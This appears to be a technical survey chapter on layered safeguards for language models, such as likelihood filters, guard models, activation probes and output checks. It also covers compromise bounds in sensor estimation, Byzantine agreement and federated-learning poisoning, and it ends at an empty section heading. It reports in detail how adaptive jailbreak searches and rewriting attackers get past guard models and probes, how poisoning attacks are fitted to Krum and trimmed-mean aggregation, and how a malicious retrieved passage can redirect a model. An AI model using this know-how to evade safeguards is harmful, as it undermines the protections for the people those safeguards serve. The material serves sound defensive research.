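An input filter usually checks a request first, using tests that need little compute. A likelihood filter, for example, blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as a string of random characters. A guard model, which is a separate language model, then classifies prompts or responses against a written policy. The system may then change the prompt, perhaps by adding a reminder to refuse harmful requests. While the main model writes its answer, an activation probe scores the model's internal activity for signs of harm. Finally, an output check examines the answer and can replace it with a refusal.

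For each token, the main model computes a long list of numbers *h*, its activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The main model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

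Developers can also use a probe to decide which prompts to send to a more expensive classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let through prompts with low probe scores, blocked those with high scores, and sent the rest to a language model. This arrangement, called a cascade, made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

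In a cascade, the second stage examines only the prompts that the first stage flags, so it cannot catch a harmful prompt that the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage misses 2% of harmful prompts and the second misses 5% of those it receives. The cascade then misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%, more than either stage's own miss rate. In a full stack, where both stages examine every prompt, only 0.1% of harmful prompts would get past both if the stages had the same miss rates and failed independently.

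In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first used a classifier to decide which prompts needed extra protection. It classified 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then removed the classifier and protected every request.

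### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, to find out whether such safeguards fail together. A likelihood filter and a token-anomaly test check for strange text. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both the prompt and the response. One probe reads an early layer of Vicuna, and another reads a middle layer. A priming prompt tells Vicuna to refuse harmful requests. A perturbation aggregator sends Vicuna four slightly garbled copies of the prompt, checks whether most of the answers are refusals, and returns an answer from the majority. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions from a separate collection.

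The attacker wanted help with 100 harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with each safeguard alone. The "fixed suffix" is a single precomputed string added to every request. The genetic search produces fluent prompts from the most successful earlier ones, and the rewriting model is a language model that revises its prompt based on Vicuna's replies. Both adapt to the safeguard.

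| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed suffix | Genetic search | Rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 32 | 74 | 22 |
| Likelihood filter | 7 | 0 | 72 | 24 |
| Token-anomaly test | 7 | 32 | 74 | 24 |
| Early-layer probe | 3 | 32 | 75 | 21 |
| Middle-layer probe | 3 | 29 | 73 | 21 |
| Priming prompt | 3 | 13 | 75 | 7 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 3 | 5 | 65 | 19 |
| Guard model | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

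The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the suffix and none of the prompts from the genetic search. A designer who tested it only on the suffix prompts would have thought it was a complete defence.

The middle-layer probe scored well on the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.933 for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, but the genetic search pushed all its prompts below the probe's threshold. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart (0.866) than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (0.643), so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

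### Three meanings of failing together

Suppose an attacker wants help with ten harmful tasks from a system that has a likelihood filter and a guard model. The attacker works on each safeguard separately, writing new prompts for each, and gets tasks 1 to 4 past the filter and the same four past the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this behaviour-level co-vulnerability, meaning that an attacker can get the same behaviours past each safeguard, though with different prompts.

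When each of those prompts goes to both safeguards, the guard blocks the ones that got past the filter, because they are fluent but openly harmful. The filter blocks the ones that got past the guard, because they hide their purpose in odd-looking text. No prompt gets past both, so prompt-level co-failure is zero.

Finally, the attacker targets both safeguards together and finds prompts that are both fluent and well disguised for tasks 1, 2 and 5. The earlier searches had missed task 5 by chance. The assembled-stack residual is the set of tasks that get through, here three out of ten.

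The three results are four, zero and three, and none could have been calculated from the others. A designer who knows that each part can be beaten separately still doesn't know whether one prompt can beat both, and testing old prompts on both parts does not show what an attacker could write for the whole stack. Parts can also change each other's inputs; for example, a priming prompt can alter what a later probe reads.

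The formula for the joint failure rate of two parts applies only to failures on the same input. An earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study measured co-vulnerability but described it as failure on the same inputs. They found the same mistake in the work they had drawn on.

### Why the baseline is 0.620

Some harmful tasks are easier to get help with than others. As in Littlewood and Strigini's model, this means that attacks on unrelated safeguards tend to succeed on the same tasks. Requests to a language model without safeguards also tend to succeed on these tasks.

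To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times against undefended Vicuna. The correlations between the runs' successes were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, that average means two runs both succeed on about 67 tasks in 100, compared with about 55 if the runs were independent. The correlation between attack successes against two safeguards has to be higher than this before it can be attributed to a weakness they share.

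No pair's correlation was clearly above the baseline. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, while the three baseline estimates differed by up to 0.094. The six pairs with the guard had correlations of 0.110 or less, mainly because the guard blocked nearly everything and so had few failures that could overlap with another safeguard's.

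Alotaibi and Ahmed also fitted a model of how much correlation task difficulty alone would produce:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α_d + u_i

*P* is the chance that an attack on task *i* gets past safeguard *d*. α_d measures how easily attacks get past the safeguard, and *u*ᵢ measures how easy the task is under any safeguard. The model assumes that safeguards fail independently once the task is known, so any correlation it predicts comes from differences in task difficulty. It predicted an average correlation of 0.487 for the 15 pairs, and the observed average was 0.585.

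These results show that most of the correlation would exist without the safeguards, so a designer cannot use the experiment to identify which parts duplicate each other. The correlation is still high, near 0.6, so the results do not show that the safeguards fail independently.

The labels behind these figures are noisy. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and when it graded the same response twice, its verdicts differed 4.7% of the time. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the model's verdicts, and found more successful attacks than the model had. With the researcher's labels, the baseline fell to 0.594 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

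### The same prompts for every part

To test whether the safeguards failed on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 prompts from the genetic searches to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them and passed on Vicuna's own answers. Their results therefore had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, which would normally suggest a shared flaw, but also with the results of using no safeguard at all. The token-anomaly test blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

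A safeguard can also block many prompts without giving much protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. The results with the probe still had a 0.965 correlation with the undefended model's results, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend sending the same prompts to the undefended model in any such test.

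### The assembled stack

A designer can predict a stack's residual without attacking the whole stack, by counting the tasks on which every part failed when tested separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of genetic searches against whole stacks. Each figure is the percentage of 300 attempts that succeeded.

| Stack | Predicted from the parts | Measured | Best part alone |
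|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Six, without the guard | 47 | 57 | 65 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly test | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Both probes | 67 | 75 | 73 |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67 | 76 | 73 |
| Token-anomaly test and aggregator | 59 | 66 | 65 |

Six parts together did better than the best of them alone by only about 7 percentage points, compared with the predicted 17. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger part alone. With all seven parts, the attack succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison.

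The prediction makes the stack look stronger than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the parts, but chance could explain much of it. The prediction counts a task only if every separate search succeeded on it, and each search misses some tasks by chance. Even with no safeguard, two searches that each succeed on 74 tasks in 100 would both succeed on only about 67. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly test blocked none of the genetic search's prompts in the separate tests, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the attack success rate against the pair was also 7 points higher than predicted.

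### What the stack refuses

Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna declined. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8% of them. The guard model and the middle-layer probe each brought this to 26%, and the priming prompt raised it to 39%.

The full stack refused 83 of 100 prompts. At least one part refused 60 of these when tested alone, and no part alone refused the other 23. The parts often refused the same prompts. If their refusals had been independent, they would have covered 81 prompts between them. On a second collection of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

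Thresholds set on one kind of text can also be much too strict for another. The middle-layer probe, set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts.

The other six parts added very little protection beyond the guard model. Under the genetic search, the guard alone let through 3.0% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts. All seven parts together let through 2.3% and refused 83%.

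### How far to trust the guard

The rewriting model got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the genetic search. It had about a thirtieth of the genetic search's budget, typically 24 candidate prompts per task instead of 720, so extra effort cannot explain its success. The genetic search wraps the request in other sentences, which the guard tends to recognise as a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting model rephrases the request itself until it looks harmless. The full stack's 2.3% comes from the genetic search alone, so another kind of attack might get through more often.

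Tests on newer models show a similar drop. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, put Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The guard reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%, but that of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, only from 50% to 39.9%. Another adaptive attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 98% of the time without the guard and 97.9% with it. Le and colleagues were comparing the guard with their own defence, which turns past successful attacks into written rules and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Their defence held the two adaptive attacks to 7.8% and 17.8%.

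### A second target

Llama-2-7b-chat, the other model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, is as old and as small as Vicuna. Even without safeguards, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15% of tasks, which was too few for a stable baseline. The three correlations between runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. None of the 300 attempts against the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused all of the harmless counterpart prompts. Llama-2 alone refused half of them.

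The result for six parts without the guard did carry over. The predicted rate was 1.3%, but the six parts together let through 6.3%, compared with 5.3% for the best part alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven parts in only one order, with the low-compute text filters first and the parts that change the prompt last. Another order could give different results, because each part that changes the prompt affects the parts that run after it. They also tested only single prompts, not longer conversations, and their results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

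### Adding an output check

Bayoumi and colleagues found a combination that did work better than its individual safeguards. Their final design marks the user's text as data and adds a safety reminder. The main model answers, then rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the user's prompt, and judges whether the answer is harmful. They tested 300 harmful requests, first with fixed prompts and then with an attacker language model that had ten attempts at each. The figures are the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

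| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| User's text marked as data | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Both, with an output check | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Qwen with fixed prompts, marking the text and adding the reminder together allowed 18.3% of attacks, hardly better than marking alone. Adding the output check reduced this to 9.7%. Both input measures rely on the model still following an instruction while it processes the attacker's text, so an attack that overcomes one often overcomes the other. The output check avoids this shared weakness because the model does not see the attacker's prompt when it judges the answer.

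The check can be no better than the model's own judgement, which may be why the adaptive attacker did much better on Qwen than on Llama. On Llama, the full defence outperformed the safety reminder alone by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

On harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the full defence raised the false refusal rate from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Most of these refusals came from the input measures, so an output check with lighter input measures might refuse fewer harmless prompts.

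### What layering costs an attacker

Cunningham, Wei and their co-authors at Anthropic have published some of the most detailed evidence on how much work it takes to break a layered defence. They paid people to try to make four successive systems answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

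| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

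The last system had just over a quarter as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the first. The counts are small, though. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also protected different Claude models.

The first improvement was to replace two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and response together. It can recognise harmful content that attackers had hidden so that neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful by itself. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so against the single classifier, and it took 100 hours. The text available to each component may therefore matter more than the number of components.

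The last system benefits from combining different parts. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more of these attacks than either did alone. However, nobody had written the attacks to beat the combination. In 1,736 hours of new attempts on the last system, no attacker got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme had done so against the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

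The refusal rates are also far below the 83% that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. Most of the difference is probably due to their prompts, which resembled harmful requests in a way that ordinary users' prompts rarely do. In the last system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the classifier never examines the rest.

Other developers' results are harder to interpret because their attackers did not adapt to the probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded attacks on Reflection AI's Beam model with a probe added. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe. The share of attempts that succeeded without setting off the probe fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and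 slowed the model's output by 0.6% when run on a separate GPU. Google DeepMind has deployed similar probes in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures safeguards by the time its experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. The institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies credits such gains to developers' effort and investment, for instance in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. The protection can be narrow. One model took his team about five hours to jailbreak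 for a restricted set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

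## Assumptions about how many parts an attacker controls

Combining several sensors, models or participants cannot protect a system if the attacker controls all of them. Designers therefore state a compromise bound, an assumption that the attacker controls at most *k* of the *n* parts, and choose a combining rule that works when that assumption holds.

### What a compromise bound gives the designer

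*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the attacker can choose any *k* of a machine's sensors, see their true readings and replace them with any values. The attacker also knows the machine's equations and has unlimited computing power, but cannot predict future noise and must attack the same sensors throughout.

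The outlier tests in many Kalman filters work only if false readings are far from the current estimate. A compromise bound makes no assumption about what false readings look like, so a guarantee based on it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker controls even one part more than the bound allows.

### Why the limit is half

Suppose four sensors measure a vehicle's position, and an attacker controls two of them. If two sensors report 10 m and the other two report 20 m, the attacker could control either pair, so the vehicle could be at either position. The readings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the readings gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a random choice is right at most half the time in at least one of the cases.

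The argument works for any number of sensors. An attacker who controls at least half of them can make them report what they would report if the vehicle were somewhere else. The defender then cannot tell from the readings alone which group is genuine, and needs outside information, such as knowing that a particular sensor is secure.

### Sparse observability

Real sensors often measure different things, so counting them is not enough. Control engineers describe a machine and its sensors with two equations:

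x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

Here *x* is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next. *C* converts the state into sensor readings *y*, and *a* is what the attacker adds to those readings, with a zero for every sensor the attacker does not control. A machine is observable if its state can be worked out from its sensor readings over time when there is no attack.

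Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a machine *s*-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any *s* sensors. They prove that, without noise, a designer can always recover the machine's exact state with up to *s* sensors under attack if and only if the machine is 2*s*-sparse observable.

The factor of two comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. One explanation has state *x* and false additions *E*, and the other has state *x′* and false additions *E′*. If *O* converts a state into all the readings over several moments, then

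O x + E = O x′ + E′, so O(x − x′) = E′ − E

Each explanation involves at most *s* attacked sensors, so the two together involve at most 2*s*. For all the other sensors, the right-hand side is zero, so *x* and *x′* would produce the same readings. If those other sensors are enough to determine the state, *x* and *x′* must be equal. Otherwise, the attacker can create a tie like the one between the two pairs of position sensors.

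### Five sensors

For example, a vehicle that moves at constant speed might have five position sensors. Any one of them is enough to observe the state, since two consecutive readings give both position and speed. The vehicle is therefore 4-sparse observable, and the designer can recover the state when up to two sensors are under attack. In the table, the true position is 10 m, and every sensor under attack reports 20 m.

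| Sensors attacked | Readings (m) | False readings if the position is 10 m | False readings if the position is 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 3 | 2 |

A designer who assumes at most two attacked sensors gets the right answer in the first two rows and the wrong answer in the last, with no sign of the error. Assuming at most three does not make the system safer, because both positions then fit the assumption in the second and third rows. The designer can no longer be sure of the answer in the second row, which assuming at most two would have determined.

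If two of the five sensors measure only speed, the vehicle tolerates fewer attacks. Its position can't be worked out without the three position sensors, so the vehicle is only 2-sparse observable, and the designer can cope with one attacked sensor. If an attacker shifts the readings of two position sensors by 10 m, those two outnumber the third, and the speed readings are consistent with both positions.

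Detecting an attack is easier than recovering from it. With five position sensors, the designer can detect attacks on up to four, because one uncompromised sensor is enough to reveal a disagreement. Mishra and colleagues relate this to error-correcting codes. If any two valid messages differ in at least five places, the receiver can detect up to four errors but correct only two.

Noise makes this harder because sensors that are not under attack then disagree too. Mishra and colleagues search for a group of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, are consistent with a Kalman filter that uses only that group. With three sensors and one under attack, they look for a consistent pair. But the number of groups grows quickly. With 20 sensors and up to five under attack, there are 15,504 groups of 15 to consider.

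These conditions also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors for the whole period. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues explain in *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) that this is realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. Their survey still gives the 2*s* condition as the requirement for exact recovery.

### A claim to do better than half

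In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Liu (2025) calls the classical condition conservative and argues that *s*-sparse observability is enough. If so, designers could recover the state even when more than half the sensors are under attack.

Liu's central theorem uses every possible set of *s* attacked sensors, calculating the state each time from the sensors outside the set. One of these sets must be the one the attacker controls, so the true state must be among the results, but the theorem does not show which result it is. In Liu's example, an attacker controls two of three sensors, and the three calculations give (1, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2). The true state is (1, 2), but the other two results are equally consistent with an attack on two sensors.

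The disagreement is over whether two competing explanations can involve different attacked sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada allow this, with up to 2*s* sensors across the two explanations. Liu requires both explanations to involve the same *s* sensors, arguing that the set of attacked sensors does not change over time. But a designer who doesn't know which sensors are in that fixed set still has to consider explanations that involve different ones.

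Liu proposes two ways to choose from the list of candidates. One removes *s* + 1 sensors at a time and looks for a state that several of the remaining groups give. In a test with six sensors, four of them under attack, this method found the true state because the two unattacked sensors both gave it, while the other four each gave a different state. However, the false signals were large constants and waves that did not imitate any single state. If the attacker had made all four sensors imitate the same false state, that state would have appeared four times and the true state twice.

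The other method keeps only candidates that follow the machine's equations of motion, but a false state that imitates a real one well would also follow them. Liu argues that such an attack is very hard because the attacker has to know the system's matrices, solve the equations and inject the right values at the right times. By Kerckhoffs' principle, a designer should assume that the attacker can do all of this.

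Liu does give a condition under which the first method always succeeds. With *q* sensors and τ extra sensors removed each time, it is

C(q, s + τ) < 2 C(q − s, τ)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The left side counts all the groups that remain after removing *s* + τ sensors, and C(*q* − *s*, τ) counts those that contain only honest sensors. If the attacker controls at least half the sensors, there are at least as many groups made up entirely of attacked sensors, so the condition fails. The guarantee therefore applies only when fewer than half the sensors are under attack, as in the classical result. Liu's methods could still be useful against accidental faults or attackers who do not coordinate their false readings.

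### Voting and agreement

If an attacker controls at most *f* parts and a trusted computer counts the votes, 2*f* + 1 parts are enough, because the honest parts, of which there are at least *f* + 1, always outnumber the others. More are needed when the parts have to agree among themselves without a trusted computer. This problem is called Byzantine agreement, after a puzzle about generals who have to coordinate an attack even though some of them may be traitors.

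Suppose computer A has to tell B and C whether to open a valve, and an attacker may control any one of the three. A tells B to open it, but C tells B that A said to keep it closed. If the attacker controls C, B should follow A's order and open the valve. If the attacker controls A, A may really have sent C the opposite order. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to open the valve in both. By the same reasoning, C has to follow the order it received from A and keep the valve closed, so B and C do opposite things when the attacker controls A.

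A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send one another the message they received from A, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If A is honest, at least two of the three versions are right. If the attacker controls A, the other three are honest, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

In general, a system whose parts must agree among themselves needs at least 3*f* + 1 parts to tolerate *f* false ones. Tolerating two false parts therefore takes seven computers, whereas five voters are enough if a trusted counter tallies their votes. Digital signatures can reduce the number of computers needed when messages arrive on time, because they prevent one computer from misreporting what another sent.

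### Combining updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, clients train the current model on their own data and send the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule and sends out the new model. The server acts as the trusted counter, so the relevant limit is half the clients. Researchers still call malicious clients Byzantine, as Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) do in *PRODIGY*.

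An update is a long list of numbers, one for each model parameter, unlike the votes of several models on one input. The simplest aggregation rule averages the clients' values for each parameter, so a single malicious client can shift the mean as far as the attacker wants.

A trimmed mean removes the β highest and β lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose five honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which have a mean of 1.2, and two malicious clients each send 100.

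| Trim at each end (β) | Values kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All seven | 29.4 |
| 1 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 100 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3 |

With β = 1, one false value survives, and the attackers can make the result as large as they like by sending larger numbers. With β = 2, the number of values trimmed from each end equals the number of attackers. Every surviving value then has at least one honest value at or above it and at least one at or below it, so the result must lie within the honest range. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median, which is also 1.3 here.

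The attackers still moved the result from 1.2 to 1.3. Sending 1.4 each would have worked just as well and looked ordinary. The trim limits how far they can move a parameter in one round, but these shifts can add up over thousands of rounds of training.

### Attacks fitted to the aggregation rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, exploited this remaining freedom. Their attack works out whether each parameter would rise or fall in the current round without an attack, and pushes it the other way. If *w* is the model the server would get without the attack, *w′* is the model it gets with it, and *s* lists the original directions as +1 or −1, the attacker tries to

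maximise sᵀ(w − w′)

To attack a trimmed mean or median, the malicious clients send values just above the highest honest value when the parameter would otherwise have fallen, and just below the lowest honest value when it would otherwise have risen.

Krum, another aggregation rule, picks a single client's update instead of averaging. With *m* clients, of which at most *c* are malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its *m* − *c* − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total. Fang and colleagues made one malicious client send an update in the harmful direction, and made the other malicious clients send near copies so that this update had close neighbours. They started with a large harmful step and halved its size until Krum picked the update.

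In the tests, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. An attacker with partial knowledge knows only the data and models of the malicious clients, while one with full knowledge knows those of every client. The table shows the share of test images that the trained neural network misclassified.

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, random updates | Digits, partial knowledge | Digits, full knowledge | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, partial knowledge |
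|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% | 29% | 73% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% | 17% | 69% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% | 17% | 57% |

The attacker stayed within every rule's compromise bound. With 100 clients, the theory behind Krum allows up to 48 malicious ones, and the trimmed mean and median allow up to 49. The server knew the exact number of malicious clients and set β to match. The guarantees still held, but they describe how the error shrinks as data grows and leave out constant factors, which can be large. The guarantees for the trimmed mean and median also cover only simple kinds of model, not neural networks.

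The attacks worked best when clients had different kinds of data, because honest updates then vary more and leave more room for false ones. Ergisi and colleagues give the same explanation for why many defences fail on such data. Their defence gives less weight to groups of suspiciously similar updates, which the attack on Krum relies on for support.

Fang and colleagues also let the server test updates on 100 labelled images and discard those that most increased the model's loss. In an experiment with a simpler classifier, this reduced the error under the trimmed-mean attack from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack. Under the Krum attack, however, the error fell only from 72% to 58%.

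Newer defences keep the same bound. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) detects malicious updates by how they change under lossy compression. The method does not require the number of malicious clients, but it assumes they are fewer than half, since a malicious majority would determine what looks normal. In tests where nine of 25 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data, it was the most accurate method in seven of 18 tests and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest.

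### How many malicious clients are realistic

Fang and colleagues found that their attacks began to work when more than 10% to 15% of clients were malicious. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could control that many.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers have assumed attackers control impossibly large numbers of clients. Google uses federated learning to train next-word prediction for its phone keyboard, Gboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker who controlled 25% of those clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares and found that even the plain mean of the clients' updates kept most of its accuracy, which fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 when 0.01% of clients were malicious. With 1% malicious, existing robust aggregation rules lost less than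 one percentage point of accuracy in most tests.

They concluded that simple defences, such as shrinking any update that exceeds a set length, are enough. However, the plain mean did less well on a dataset of handwritten characters, where one malicious client in 10,000 reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, explain that the two sides consider different attackers. Studies of compromised clients usually assume that the attacker controls fewer than 1% of clients, because taking over real phones is expensive. Studies of fake clients assume more than 10%, because one computer can imitate many phones. Gboard has protections against fake clients, but applications built on third-party software may not.

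They also tested a hybrid attacker who takes over a few real clients, uses their data to generate similar images, and gives these to many fake clients. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with the median rule when 20% of clients were malicious. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The costs assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in a hundred has the right application and data.

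| Attacker | Real clients taken over | Fake clients | Cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised clients only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Taking over one real client did nearly as much damage as taking over 200, at about an eightieth of the cost. Limiting how many real devices an attacker can break into therefore doesn't limit how many clients they control, unless the server can keep fake clients out.

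Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, take the side of Shejwalkar and colleagues. They point out that servers usually pick a random selection of clients for each round, whereas many attacks assume a fixed number of malicious clients every time. If the server picks ten of 100 clients, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four in a given round has to control 71 of the 100, by their calculation. (The number is 69 if the server never picks the same client twice in a round.)

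Random selection can also help the attacker, who may not need to succeed in every round. *FedLNS* (2026) describes a defence that relies on a median and models the number of malicious clients in a random selection with the hypergeometric distribution. On average, malicious clients make up the same share of the selection as of all clients, but their share varies from round to round. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and ten picked per round, at least five of the ten are malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. Over 500 rounds, the attacker can expect to control the median about 13 times.

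Attacks in the disputed range also continue to improve. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack that works without coordination between malicious clients. Its effect grew as the share of malicious clients rose from 1% to 30%. Only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, so many deployed systems would have little protection against such attacks.

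### Certificates from isolating the sources

Some designs use an assumed limit on the number of malicious sources to prove that a particular answer is safe. They process the sources separately until the last step, so each malicious source can affect only one vote.

A designer can split the training examples into 100 groups, train a separate classifier on each, and have the classifiers vote on each new image. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based only on its content, so adding one does not move the others. An attacker who adds or removes an example therefore changes only one classifier.

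Suppose 62 classifiers vote "cat", 30 vote "dog" and 8 vote for other labels. The most damaging thing an attacker can do with one training example is to turn a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog". After *r* such changes, "cat" still wins if

62 − r > 30 + r, so r < 16

An attacker cannot change this answer by adding or removing 15 or fewer training examples, whatever those examples contain. If the vote had been 48 to 44, the same calculation would have guaranteed the answer against the addition or removal of only one example.

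The defence reduces accuracy because each classifier learns from a hundredth of the data. Federated versions have a similar drawback. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients and no attack, a certified ensemble was 74.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for the plain mean. It also used much more memory on each client.

Designers can protect a language model that answers from retrieved documents in the same way. If the model reads ten passages together, a single malicious passage can contain instructions that change how the model treats the other nine. In an isolated design, the model answers from each passage separately, and a simple rule combines the answers. Suppose six passages lead to "1912", two to "1914" and two to no answer. Changing one passage can at worst make the vote five to three. Changing two can make it four to four, so the certificate covers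 one corrupted passage but not two.

This works less well for questions that require combining facts from several passages. The bound also has to cover the passages the search step returns, not only the documents the attacker has altered. Someone who can publish many pages on a topic may fill several of the ten places, just as an attacker can add fake clients to federated learning.

### Parts that fall together

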